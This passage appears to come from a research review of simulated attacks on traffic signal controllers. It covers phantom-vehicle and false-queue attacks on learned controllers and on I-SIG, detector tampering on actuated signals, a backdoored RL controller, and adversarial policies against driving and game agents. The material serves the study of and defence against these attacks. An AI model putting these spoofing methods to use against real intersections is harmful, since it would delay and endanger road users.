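The two white-box results come from a separate set of ten runs, in which the main surrogate attack reached 16.4 seconds.

The attacker who always reports the maximum did at least as much damage as the one with the surrogate, despite not observing the signal, training a surrogate or computing anything. This is because the attacker controls two numbers and can only raise them, so a surrogate adds little, and its calculations mostly push both numbers to the cap. The surrogate attack added phantoms in 77 percent of intervals and the simple rule added them in all intervals, which may explain the simple rule's small lead.

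Saleh and colleagues call random inflation a failure, but it nearly doubled the average wait at the lower budget and tripled it at the higher one. They attribute its weaker effect to spreading the phantoms instead of concentrating them. The number of phantoms may matter just as much. If random reports average half the cap, a cap of twenty gives about ten phantoms per lane, and the resulting wait of 16.2 seconds is close to the wait with a constant ten.

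The attack at critical moments appears harmless in the table, but the comparison probably understates its effectiveness. Saleh and colleagues adapted the idea from *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System* (2024), a study of several learned signals that work together. In that study, the attacker saves a limited number of attacks for the states where they do the most damage, and it substantially reduced the performance of the simulated signals. In Cologne, almost no states met the adapted rule's threshold, and the attacker acted in about 4 percent of intervals. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would need a new threshold for each setting.

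Access to the controller's parameters helped the attacker little when the attacker could only add vehicles on one approach. Under those limits, the white-box attack reached 17.0 seconds, less than the simple rule reached in the main runs. Without them, the attack could alter all sixteen input numbers and reached 56.4 seconds. Making it harder to falsify data from several approaches would therefore have protected this intersection far more than keeping the network's parameters secret.

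This conclusion may not apply to every signal. The Cologne controller gives more green time to longer queues, so the harmful direction is obvious in advance. If a controller also uses speeds, or divides waiting time by the number of vehicles, adding a phantom vehicle could help or hurt an approach, and an attacker would gain more from studying the controller's behavior.

### Who bears the delay

In the two-queue calculation, phantoms barely shortened the queue on their own approach but more than tripled the other queue. The pattern was the same in the Cologne simulation, where ten phantoms per lane cut the average wait in the northern lanes from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds but raised it on the other three approaches from 3.2 to 14.8. These averages cover only vehicles in the eight controlled lanes, so they do not combine into the network-wide 15.4 seconds. Saleh and colleagues write in the preprint's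 text that the honest waits for each approach have not yet been measured, but they include them in a figure, from sixteen runs.

False data could slow traffic by making the signal change too often, since every change requires three seconds of yellow, or by making it give green to an approach that doesn't need it. In Cologne, the attack had the second effect. Without an attack, the controller changed phase at 82 percent of its decisions and spent 25 percent of the time on yellow. These figures fell to 54 and 16 percent with ten phantoms per lane, and to 42 and 13 percent with twenty. The northern approach's share of green rose from 46 percent without an attack to 66 percent with ten phantoms per lane and 72 percent with twenty, so the signal spent much more of its green time on traffic that did not exist.

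This attack gains little for a driver who only wants to get through the intersection faster. Vehicles on the northern approach waited 2.2 seconds on average without it, so no attack could have saved them more than that. Always reporting the maximum saved 0.1 seconds. Random inflation, which did much less harm to other drivers, saved the most and cut the northern wait to 1.1 seconds. Always reporting the maximum may save less because a controller that receives very large northern queues holds one northern phase for too long, while vehicles in the other northern lane wait for a different phase. Drivers may have more to gain at the heaviest demand, but the preprint gives no northern wait without the attack at that level for comparison.

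Saleh and colleagues argue that the surrogate is still useful because it lets the attacker choose between disruption and selfish gain, but they do not report separate results for the two goals. The attacker can only raise the same two numbers in either case, so both goals would often lead to the same false report. The evidence shows that the attack shifts delay onto other drivers, but not whether an attacker can choose how much delay to shift.

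A group of drivers might have more to gain. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems* (Qu, Tang and Ma, first appeared in 2021) studied vehicles that cooperate in sending false information to reduce their own total travel time. The attack software, CollusionVeh, encodes the traffic situation, lets the colluding vehicles communicate, and learns what each should report.

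The colluders saved significant travel time, but the benefit shrank as more vehicles joined, probably because they were competing for green time. When colluders arrive from different directions, their exaggerations partly cancel out, and if everyone exaggerates equally, nobody gains an advantage. The shrinking benefit would tend to limit the growth of such a selfish scheme, but it would not limit an attacker who wants to delay everyone.

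Results like these should be compared with a simple rule in which every colluder always exaggerates by the same amount. If that rule saves as much time as the trained attack, as a similar rule did in Cologne, then the danger comes from the signal's reliance on reports, and the attacker's skill hardly matters. The Cologne attack also needed only one transmitter, while Qu and colleagues' drivers had to agree on a plan and exchange information on the road.

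### Attacked signals and fixed-time control

Even if an attack triples waiting times under learned signals, a city would have to compare those waits with the waits under its existing signals. At Cologne, the average wait without an attack was 33.6 seconds shorter with the learned controller than with the fixed-time plan. Ten phantom vehicles per lane reduced that advantage by about 30 percent. Twenty reduced it by 65 percent, or 69 percent if the attacker always reported the maximum. Even then, the average wait was at least 10 seconds shorter than with the fixed-time plan.

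This result depends partly on the experiment's cap on phantoms. Raising the cap from ten to twenty per lane added 11.8 seconds to the wait with the surrogate and 10.9 with the simple rule. If the wait kept rising at the same rate, either attack would reach the fixed-time level at about thirty phantoms per lane. The wait may rise more slowly than this extrapolation assumes, because real queues on the other approaches also grow and eventually get a green light. But an attacker who can already invent twenty phantoms per lane could also invent thirty, unless the intersection rejects implausible counts.

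The other choice is the fixed-time plan, and Saleh and colleagues do not state how they set it. Their Cologne intersection comes from RESCO, a public collection of simulated signal-control tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) presented RESCO with road layouts and traffic demand from two German cities. RESCO's own fixed-time baseline takes its green times from the traffic scenario and does not optimise them.

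The fixed-time plan may have been weak, because the learned controller cut the average wait by 86 percent compared with it, more than other studies report. Ault and Sharon cite earlier work in which learned control cut delay by up to 73 percent compared with fixed-time signals and by up to 19 percent compared with an actuated signal. Kwesiga and colleagues found a reduction of 11 to 32 percent, also compared with an actuated signal. These studies measured different intersections in different ways, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, a fixed-time plan with a wait below 27 seconds would have reversed the result at the higher budget.

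The network-wide average also doesn't show how the delay varies by approach. Saleh and colleagues report waits by approach for ten phantoms per lane, but not for twenty or for fixed timing. Some drivers on the eastern, southern or western approaches may have waited longer under attack than with fixed timing, even though the average driver did not.

### Four intersections in Minnesota

In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) simulated four real intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using peak and off-peak traffic volumes from the county. Each signal had its own deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how good each possible action is in the current situation. Its inputs were the numbers of vehicles that had arrived and departed in each group of lanes. The fixed-time signals used for comparison followed Webster's method,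 a standard way to calculate cycle length and green times from traffic volumes.

The attack was much simpler than the one in Cologne. The attacker picked one phase at random, drew a random number of vehicles, and added it to the counts for that phase, at all four intersections. The number's average ranged from one vehicle in the mildest attack to five in the most severe. Stern and Kiani excluded negative numbers because these might cancel the effect of earlier false counts. They ran each attack ten times and counted stopped vehicles over 45 minutes.

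In off-peak traffic without an attack, the learned signals left fewer vehicles stopped than the fixed-time plan. They performed worse as the attacks became more severe. The report's wording suggests that they ended up worse than the fixed-time plan, but it could mean only that they did worse than before. Stern and Kiani plot the results as curves but give no numbers, so it is hard to tell how large any shortfall was. In peak traffic, demand exceeded what the intersections could handle, and queues were unstable under every controller. The learned signals did better than fixed timing before the attack and got worse during it.

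In its summary of the work, *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies says the learned controller's performance "deteriorated quickly", while the fixed-time controller was unaffected. Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof" with respect to cybersecurity. False traffic data can't affect them because they don't use traffic data, but an intruder who gets into the signal cabinet can still change the timing plan.

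The two simulations differ in nearly every respect that could influence the comparison:

| | Cologne | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | One | Four |
| Learning method | PPO | DQN |
| Training decisions per signal | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Time between decisions | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Fixed-time plan | Origin not stated | Webster's method |
| False data | Up to 10 or 20 vehicles in each lane of one approach | 1 to 5 vehicles on average, on a random phase at every signal |
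| Main measure | Average waiting time | Number of stopped vehicles |

Each Minnesota controller trained on about 100 minutes of simulated traffic, while the Cologne controller trained on the equivalent of more than eleven days. A briefly trained network may do well in familiar traffic but respond erratically to counts that were rare in its training. Stern and Kiani chose the DQN partly because they expected it to generalise to altered states, but so little training may have limited this ability.

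The Minnesota attack also looks smaller than it probably was. If the vehicle counts cover one three-second step, most real counts off-peak would be zero, one or two, far fewer than the five false arrivals. The random choice of phase could do more harm by making a different movement look urgent at each decision. A signal that responded every time would keep changing and lose green time with each change. In Cologne, by contrast, the phantoms were always on the same approach, and the signal changed less often during the attack than before it.

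The difference in results may be due as much to the fixed-time plans as to the attacks. Webster's method fits green times to the traffic volumes at the intersection, so the Minnesota plan was probably a stronger baseline than the one in Cologne. The gap between learned and fixed-time signals is even smaller in off-peak traffic, because queues are short under any reasonable plan, so the learned signal has little advantage to lose under attack.

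Neither study isolates any of these factors, but I think the baseline and the training matter most, because together they determine how far a learned controller can deteriorate before it performs worse than fixed timing.

 A direct test would run both controllers at the same intersection against a Webster plan and expose them to both attacks.

RESCO also includes a rule-based "greedy" controller that would be a useful third controller in such a test. It gives green to the phase with the most vehicles waiting and approaching, much like the rule in the two-queue calculation, so it would also respond to phantoms. If its performance fell as much as the learned controller's, learning would not be the source of the weakness. Saleh and colleagues blame the reporting channel and not the policy, but they attacked only learned controllers, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

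### Attackers that learn

In several studies the attacker uses reinforcement learning too. Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*, trained a DQN to carry out a Sybil attack. The signal followed a hand-written rule, re-evaluated every five seconds, that gave green to the movements with the longest average wait. Saleh and colleagues list this work among attacks on learned signals, although only the attacker used learning.

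At each step the attacker could add no vehicle, one vehicle, or two vehicles on opposite approaches. It received a reward for the total waiting time at the intersection, minus a penalty for its action. The penalty was meant to reflect cost, but it depended on the action's position in a list. Adding one vehicle in the northbound left-turn lane carried twice the penalty of adding a pair on the eastbound and westbound approaches, which makes the attacker's choice of lanes hard to interpret.

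Simulations can exaggerate the damage done by fake vehicles. A fake vehicle exists only as radio messages, but a simulator treats it as a solid object, so real vehicles get stuck behind it. To correct for this, Irfan and colleagues removed each fake vehicle once it braked harder than about 1 metre per second squared. In their comparison, an earlier attack without this correction caused longer waits for through traffic, and they attribute part of the difference to this queuing.

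The correction also means that fake vehicles can delay traffic on the approach where they appear, the opposite of their effect in Cologne. The signal divides the total waiting time on a movement by the number of vehicles approaching. If five real vehicles have waited 20 seconds each, the average is 20 seconds. Adding five fake vehicles that are still moving, with zero waiting time, lowers the average to 10 seconds, and the movement may lose its green. A selfish driver's rule of adding as many fake vehicles as possible to their own approach would then backfire.

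The attack raised waiting times on the approaches well above the normal level of under 10 seconds per vehicle, and total waiting time settled at a high level after about eleven training episodes. The attacker added roughly 1,000 fake vehicles per 1,000-step episode, or about one per step, which is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of adding vehicles too gradually for anyone to notice. Irfan and colleagues left attacks on learned signals to future work.

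Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, attacked a learned signal controller. In cooperative perception, connected vehicles report their own position and the other vehicles that their sensors detect. This helps a signal when few vehicles have radios, because one equipped vehicle can report many unequipped ones. It also means that an attacker no longer needs a separate identity for every phantom vehicle, because one fake vehicle can claim to have detected the others.

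The attacker chose an approach road and how many fake detections to add, and incurred a penalty for each one. The signal could only continue the current phase or move to the next in a fixed order, whereas the Cologne controller could pick any phase. The attack increased average vehicle delay by 62.5 percent. According to a poster on the work by Li and colleagues, the attacker receives the same information as the controller, including vehicle counts and speeds on every segment. The attack is black-box, but this attacker knows far more about the traffic than the one in Cologne.

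The 62.5 percent increase is much smaller than the near-tripling in Cologne, but the two numbers measure different things. Li and colleagues' attacker had a reason to limit the number of phantoms, and the fixed phase order may have reduced the damage by making it harder to skip an approach. Li and colleagues' work was still in progress when it appeared in August 2025. Its main contribution is a plausible way for one set of credentials to produce many false vehicles, which Saleh and colleagues had to assume was possible.

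Most earlier attacks on learned signals required more access, with some using the network's parameters and others altering the reward during training. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) describes an attack in which the controller behaves normally until a vehicle drives in a particular way. Someone must first have planted this response in the controller, but a check for false vehicles would not catch the trigger, because it is a real movement that the sensors may report correctly. These studies established that learned signals can be misled, and the newer ones give a better idea of what an outsider could do.

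### What the simulations leave out

The controllers in Cologne and Minnesota depend on complete vehicle counts, which connected vehicles alone cannot yet supply. If a signal also used pavement loops, their data could show that a lane is empty when false reports place twenty vehicles in it. A method that estimates the number of unequipped vehicles could instead worsen the attack, for example by counting several vehicles for each false report. Stern and Kiani acknowledge that their results depend on assumptions about how drivers and road authorities will adopt technology that is not yet widespread.

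The simulated signals also have fewer safeguards than many real ones. The Cologne controller can choose any phase every ten seconds, and its description includes no rule guaranteeing each approach a green light within a set time. Such a rule would limit waits on the other three approaches, whatever the northern reports contained. The policies were frozen, and no operator noticed the queues or switched the signal to a fixed plan. An operator might recognise a tripled waiting time within minutes, but a smaller attack could last much longer.

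The measurements may understate some of the longest waits. Irfan and colleagues note that accumulated waiting time in SUMO, the simulator they used, covers only a vehicle's last 100 seconds. Saleh and colleagues also used SUMO and reported accumulated waiting time. If they kept the 100-second limit, a driver who waited four minutes would be recorded as waiting at most 100 seconds. This error could affect both the attacked approaches and the fixed-time plan, so it could shift the comparison in either direction.

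None of these experiments shows how far the effects of one false report would spread. The Cologne simulation has a single intersection, and the Minnesota attacker falsified data at all four intersections at once. A queue that reaches back to the intersection upstream would block vehicles there even if that intersection received accurate data. A false report could also reduce congestion downstream, since a signal that holds traffic back lets fewer vehicles through.

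## Attacks on connected signal systems that do not learn

The Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), a prototype sponsored by USDOT, can help test whether false reports work because a neural network responds badly to unusual input or because the signal accepts what vehicles report. I-SIG calculates its timings from an explicit traffic model and has no learned component, which should protect it in the first case but not help much in the second. Its code is public, and its developers ran it at real intersections in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, found that false data from a single vehicle could add about two thirds to the total delay at a simulated intersection.

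### How I-SIG plans its greens

I-SIG receives Basic Safety Messages through the roadside unit. For each vehicle within about 300 metres, it estimates how many seconds the vehicle will take to reach the stop line and which phase the vehicle needs. It enters these estimates in an arrival table with a row for each second from 0 to 130 and a column for each of eight phases. Stopped vehicles go in the row for zero seconds.

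An algorithm called Controlled Optimization of Phases (COP) then searches for the phase order and green times with the lowest total delay. It estimates when the queue ahead of each vehicle will clear, and counts the time between the vehicle's arrival and its release as delay. A vehicle that will arrive 10 seconds from now but cannot leave until 35 seconds from now adds 25 seconds of delay. COP skips any phase that no vehicle needs.

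Each plan is a series of stages. One stage covers the four phases of one street, and the next covers the four phases of the cross street. I-SIG carries out the first stage, fixes the phase order for the second, and then plans again with new data.

If fewer than 95 percent of vehicles have radios, I-SIG first estimates where the others are. In each lane, it finds the stopped vehicle with a radio that is farthest from the stop line and assumes that a queue fills the lane up to that point, with one vehicle every 6.56 metres. A single such vehicle stopped about 130 metres back therefore leads I-SIG to assume a queue of 20. I-SIG also uses a model of how drivers follow each other to add vehicles without radios between the moving ones.

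### A late arrival that never comes

COP can in principle plan as many stages as it needs to serve every vehicle, but the roadside units were too slow for this. A plan has to be ready within the minimum green time, usually 5 to 7 seconds, and the developers told Chen and colleagues that planning three stages took more than three seconds on their equipment. The developers therefore limited COP to two stages. This seemed to do little harm, since two-stage plans caused only 6.5 percent more delay than five-stage plans in simulated traffic without an attack.

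The limit means each phase gets only one green in the plan. Among the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved, the software chooses the one with the least delay. If a vehicle reports that it is far away and moving slowly, COP has to keep that vehicle's phase green until the vehicle is due to arrive or the green reaches its maximum. COP may also lengthen earlier phases, while traffic on the cross street waits. Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage".

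The attacker has one vehicle with valid credentials, which reports its true identity but a false position and speed. The vehicle can be parked near the intersection. The attacker knows the signal-control algorithm and its settings.

To find the worst case, Chen and colleagues tried every combination of arrival time and phase, 1,048 in all, on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, each typically containing more than 100 vehicles. In 99.9 percent of snapshots, at least one combination increased the delay, and the worst one increased it by 68.1 percent on average.

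With five stages, the average worst case fell to 11.5 percent, because COP could leave the late vehicle for a later green. Making that vehicle wait added only 20 to 50 seconds to the total delay, so COP usually extended a green by no more than 4 seconds to serve it. Most of the remaining damage came from false requests for phases that COP would otherwise have skipped. Each false request wasted at least 7 seconds of green on an empty lane.

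### Whether the attack cancels the benefit of I-SIG

Chen and colleagues write that I-SIG reduces total delay by 26.6 percent, that the attack increases it by 68.1 percent, and that an attacked intersection is therefore 23.4 percent worse off than one without I-SIG. The last figure is calculated from the other two (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234), not measured by directly comparing an attacked I-SIG with an ordinary signal.

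The two inputs also come from different settings. Chen and colleagues attribute the 26.6 percent to tests at real intersections, but they cite the project's concept of operations, which normally describes how a system is meant to work. The 68.1 percent is a worst case for isolated moments at a generic intersection, with delays estimated by COP's own method.

A more realistic simulation gave a similar increase in delay, so the attack seems about as harmful as the snapshots suggest. Chen and colleagues filmed a real intersection for an hour, counted the vehicles, and reproduced the traffic in VISSIM, a commercial simulator. They attacked every planning decision for an hour and measured the delay from the simulated vehicles' movements. With all vehicles equipped and two-stage planning, the delay rose by 66.7 percent. The comparison with an ordinary signal still depends on the 26.6 percent figure.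 If that figure is right, an attack has to increase delay by more than 36 percent to cancel the benefit of I-SIG.

### False queues and blocked turn lanes

When only some vehicles have radios, the attacker can instead report a stopped vehicle at the far end of a nearly empty lane. I-SIG then estimates that a queue fills the lane, so one false vehicle can count as dozens and the attacker doesn't need a Sybil attack.

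The table shows how much total delay increased in the hour-long simulations, averaged over three runs. The attacker used late arrivals against two-stage planning and false queues against five-stage planning. I-SIG does not estimate queues when all vehicles are equipped, so in that case the attacker replaced the false queues with requests for skipped phases or slightly extended greens.

| Vehicles with radios | Two-stage planning | Five-stage planning |
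|---|---|---|
| 100% | +66.7% | +4.8% |
| 75% | +61.7% | +181.6% |
| 50% | +64.2% | +193.3% |
| 25% | +46.2% | +133.2% |

Planning further ahead nearly eliminates the harm when every vehicle is equipped, but makes it much worse when some are not. A five-stage plan may postpone real vehicles to a later green if this appears to reduce total delay. When that green approaches, a new false queue can make COP postpone them again. A two-stage plan has to serve them in the only green it gives them, so the effect does not build up this way. In single snapshots, false queues increased delay under five-stage planning by only about 34 percent.

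The attack affects left-turn lanes most because they are short. COP counts a large false queue in the through lanes and gives them long greens. Meanwhile, the left-turn queue grows until it spills out of its lane and blocks a through lane, trapping real through traffic behind the turning vehicles. COP counts both the real and the false through vehicles, more than 80 in some cases, and gives the left turn only its minimum green. The few turning vehicles that leave are replaced by others, so the through lane remains blocked.

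In one run with 75 percent of vehicles equipped, this blockage began on the northbound approach after about 19 minutes. It cleared ten minutes later but returned within a minute, and it kept clearing and returning until the end of the hour. A trip through the intersection normally took about 28 seconds. During the jam, about half of the vehicles took nearly three minutes, and 22 percent took more than seven. At least one approach was blocked in every experiment with false queues.

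Here the badly timed signal creates a real obstruction, so the false reports indirectly reduce the number of vehicles that can leave on a green. False reports alone did not have this effect in the earlier two-queue calculation. Even if the false data were removed, traffic would not return to normal until the blocked lanes had cleared.

Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years after a federal mandate for 95 percent of vehicles to have connected-vehicle radios. Maricopa County has roughly 400 equipped vehicles, far below that share. I-SIG would therefore need its queue estimates for decades, so faster roadside computers alone would not make it safe.

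### Attackers who do not know the algorithm

The attacker in Chen and colleagues' study can run a copy of I-SIG and test false reports on it. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who does not know the control logic and has to learn it from the messages that vehicles and the signal broadcast.

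Huang and colleagues' attacker trains a surrogate of two decision trees, which predict green times by applying a series of if-then rules. The training and validation data came from 30 hours of simulated traffic, with 2,206 signal plans. Of six possible inputs, including queue length and flow rate, the best predictions needed only the number of approaching vehicles and the estimated arrival time of the last one. The surrogate predicted the length of a stage to within 1.3 seconds on average. When it controlled the signal in place of I-SIG, total delay rose by only 1.5 percent.

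The attacker then used the surrogate to find the false data that would change the signal plan most. Adding one false vehicle per plan, with a late arrival time, increased delay by 19 percent. When the attacker changed only the number of approaching vehicles, adding up to ten false ones increased delay by 23 percent. The extra vehicles added little further delay, perhaps because the attacker did not combine them with a late arrival.

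These increases are about a third of what Chen and colleagues found, but the studies differ in more than the attacker's knowledge. Huang and colleagues simulated a different intersection, with equal traffic on every movement. Their attacker also maximised the change in the plan, which does not necessarily cause the most delay. Since the surrogate copied I-SIG so closely, I suspect the attacker's goal mattered more than its lack of source code.

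Making the false vehicle look plausible also limits the damage. Feng and colleagues tested I-SIG with simulated traffic and real radios at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles. They required the false vehicle to stay within speed and acceleration limits, keep a safe distance from the vehicles around it, and follow the one ahead as a human driver would. With all vehicles equipped, the attacker found a suitable path in only 22 of 42 signal cycles, because real vehicles left too little room. The attack still increased delay by 23.0 percent.

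With half the vehicles equipped, which left more room for false ones, late arrivals increased delay by 17.6 percent and false queues increased it by 8.7 percent. Chen and colleagues' false queues increased delay by 193.3 percent at the same share of equipped vehicles. However, their attacker could choose the most damaging lane for each plan, while Feng and colleagues' attacker always used the westbound through movement and claimed a queue of 15 vehicles.

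Delay would have to rise by 36 percent to cancel the claimed benefit of I-SIG, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues found an increase that large. After a 23 percent increase, delay would still be about 10 percent lower than without the system.

### Signals with simpler rules

Actuated signals neither learn nor optimise a plan, but false data can disrupt them too. Feng and colleagues refer to their own earlier study, from 2018, in which one compromised vehicle detector affected a whole corridor. That study treats the attack as an optimisation problem:

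maximise D(A), subject to |S| ≤ B and max(n − ε, 0) ≤ n′ ≤ min(n + ε, N)

D(A) is the total delay under attack A, S is the set of places where the attacker falsifies data, and B is the maximum number of such places. At each place, n is the true number of vehicles, n′ is the reported number, and N is the most that could fit. The limit ε keeps the false count close to the true one, which makes the attack harder to notice.

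The traffic model divides the road into 30-metre cells, each with room for four vehicles per lane. It treats traffic as a flow, so a cell can hold a fraction of a vehicle. An actuated signal extends a green as long as the cell at the stop line is at least a quarter full. A change of half a vehicle, the limit used in the experiments, can therefore determine whether the green continues.

At a hypothetical intersection with four phases, the attacker could add vehicles to each phase, subtract them, or leave the phase alone, which gives 80 possible attacks. The worst attack hid vehicles on the main through phase and added them to both phases of the cross street, raising total delay to about six times its normal level.

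Another attack reduced the delay by about 5 percent, from 38,396 to 36,441 seconds. It hid vehicles on the two left-turn phases, which carried little traffic. The actuated rule had been extending the left-turn greens for longer than was efficient. With the vehicles hidden, these greens ended sooner and left more time for the busier through phases. An attacker who assumes that any false report causes delay may therefore reduce delay by mistake.

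The same study attacked an optimising controller similar to I-SIG but without the two-stage limit. The worst attack increased delay by only 34 percent, even though the attacker could falsify data along whole approaches, not just at the stop line. The comparison with the actuated signal somewhat favours the optimiser, because the 30 attacks on the optimiser either added vehicles to all the chosen approaches or subtracted vehicles from all of them, while the worst attack on the actuated signal did both at once. Even so, the result does not suggest that simpler control is safer.

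The study also simulated six actuated intersections along Plymouth Road in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The attacker could falsify up to four of the 20 phases, which allowed 87,440 attacks. Testing all of them took about 14 hours on 20 processor cores. A faster search that chose one phase at a time needed only 148 simulations and found the same best attack on one or two phases. On three or four phases, its attack was nearly as damaging as the best one.

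The most damaging attack on a single phase used one false detector to hide vehicles on the main road at the second intersection. The main road's green there always ended at its minimum length, and the queue spread back through the third, fourth and fifth intersections. Detectors at those intersections correctly reported vehicles waiting on the main road, so the signals kept extending the green even though the queue ahead blocked those vehicles. This also made traffic on the side streets wait longer.

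This attacker needs more access than the one with a connected vehicle, because hiding a real vehicle from I-SIG requires control of a detector, while a false message can add a vehicle to its data.

Phantom vehicles can also have opposite effects under different signal rules. In *An Innovative Attack Modelling and Attack Detection Approach*, Dasgupta, Hollis and colleagues (2021) simulated a signal that gives green to the movement with the longest average wait. New phantom vehicles lower the average wait on their approach, so that approach loses its green, as in Irfan and colleagues' simulation of a similar rule. An attacker who expected the signal to behave like I-SIG would delay the wrong road.

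Dasgupta and colleagues call their version "slow poisoning" because the attacker adds phantom vehicles gradually to avoid a sudden jump in the count. After the attack began, the number of vehicles on the eastbound approach rose for several minutes, then fell as longer waits led the signal to give that approach more green time, before surging five more times. The paper does not report how much delay the attack added, and its simulator seems to treat the phantom vehicles as solid objects, which may exaggerate the extra queue.

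Small changes to a hand-written rule can also affect its vulnerability to false data. *Falsified Data Attack on Backpressure-based Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Yen, Ghosal and Zhang, 2018) compared four versions of backpressure control, which favours movements with heavy traffic waiting upstream and room downstream. The attacker falsified vehicles' arrival times. According to Dasgupta and colleagues' summary, a version based on delay was more vulnerable than one based on the sum of delays but distributed delay more fairly between vehicles.

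### Changes since the first I-SIG studies

In 2018, Chen and colleagues wrote that I-SIG was being deployed in Tampa, Florida, as part of a federal pilot programme. In 2022, Feng and colleagues described signals controlled by connected-vehicle data as still mostly in research and development, and knew of no real attacks on them. Vehicles could request priority at the 2026 demonstrations in Texas and Utah, so an attacker there would have had more reason to pose as an ambulance than to fake a queue. Feng and colleagues mentioned such impersonation but did not test it.

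US regulators have also reassigned the relevant radio frequencies from Dedicated Short Range Communications, the standard that I-SIG used, to a cellular-based standard called C-V2X. Feng and colleagues expect the change not to affect these attacks, because both standards use the same security layer and the same vehicle messages.

Some later research concentrated on defence, such as *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Niu and colleagues, 2021). The newer attacks by Li and colleagues (2025) and Saleh and colleagues (2026) targeted signals with learned controllers. Li and colleagues exploited cooperative perception, which could create a similar problem for I-SIG even without the queue estimate that Chen and colleagues used.

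### Whether learning makes a signal more vulnerable

The evidence from I-SIG and actuated control shows that a controller can be vulnerable without learning. These controllers all treat a reported vehicle as real and give it green time that other vehicles need. This supports Saleh and colleagues' view that the vulnerability comes from the reporting channel.

Learning makes weaknesses harder to explain and repair. Chen and colleagues traced I-SIG's worst failure when all vehicles were equipped to the two-stage limit, asked the developers why they had chosen it, and showed that planning more stages mostly removed the problem. They could also explain why a late vehicle gained only about 4 seconds of green from a five-stage plan. A neural network has no comparable set of explicit planning rules to inspect. Engineers can still test every false report within a given limit, but the results may not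 apply to the next version of the network. Saleh and colleagues' five controllers differed only in their random starting points, yet some were easier to mislead than others.

The explicit calculation in I-SIG does not guarantee low delay either. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, each green lasts at most 30 seconds and each change of phase takes 4, so a full cycle of four phases takes at most 136 seconds. A real vehicle at the stop line gets a green at least that often, whatever false vehicles the attacker adds. This limit comes from the signal's timing rules, which could also apply to a learned controller, and it restricts only the time until the next green. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the approach jammed even though left-turning drivers got their minimum greens.

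A trained network may avoid some weaknesses of explicit planning. It does most of its computation before installation, so a slow roadside unit need not limit it to planning two stages ahead. It also has no built-in rule that it must serve every reported vehicle in the next green, and it could learn not to delay everyone else for long to serve one distant vehicle. But training does not guarantee this, and a network trained only on honest reports has had no examples from which to learn to discount reported vehicles that never arrive.

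## Simulated attacks on driving policies by other vehicles

Drivers in ordinary training traffic do not try to make a driving policy crash, so the policy can be unprepared for one that does. A signal controller trained only on honest reports can have a similar gap. Researchers test for this weakness by adding a hostile driver to the simulator, which learns by trial and error how to make the victim fail. These attacks are physical, so better sensor data would not prevent the crash. The attackers in these simulations are other cars, though pedestrians and loose objects could do similar harm. The method comes from research on simulated games, where it is easier to show that the weakness lies in the victim's policy.

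### Adversarial policies in simulated games

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked policies that other researchers had trained to play two-player games in a robotics simulator. In one game, a humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. In others, robots take and defend penalty kicks or wrestle in a ring. These policies had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, which should have prepared them for many styles of play.

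The attacker controls only the opponent and has black-box access to the victim, whose actions it can observe as often as necessary. Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's policy, which they consider realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. They trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the number used to train the victim. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of a game if it won and a negative one if it lost or drew.

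In the running game, the adversary stopped the runner in 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal opponent. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

The adversary could have achieved a high win rate by becoming a better blocker, without exploiting any weakness in the runner. To test this, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's observed position with a fixed, typical value. Blinding the runner raised the normal opponent's win rate from 47 to 78 percent, but against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99 percent of games. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

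Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner would fail against any opponent that behaved strangely, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1 percent of the running and wrestling games, although they won 30 to 50 percent of the penalty kicks. Most victims could therefore cope with unfamiliar behaviour that nobody had optimised against them. The adversary also produced highly unusual activity inside the victim's network, but the random opponent produced activity almost as unusual and rarely won, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failures.

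The attack was weaker when the adversary had less freedom. In wrestling, a player loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. The adversary did much worse still when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. The victim then observed 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints instead of 24, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim becomes more vulnerable as the attacker controls more of its input.

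If this holds for driving, a policy that receives a short list of vehicle positions and speeds should be harder to confuse than one that receives camera images. But the evidence is thin. The two kinds of robot also differ in shape and balance, and a four-legged robot is harder to knock over whatever it observes.

### From a game opponent to a hostile driver

Gleave and colleagues chose to study zero-sum games. They mention earlier work by Behzadan and Munir, who tested automated vehicles against a hostile car, but point out that even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving. Drivers rely on each other to stay in lane, and a driver who didn't trust others to do so could never pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road. A crash with a hostile driver is therefore much weaker evidence of a bad policy than a loss in a zero-sum game.

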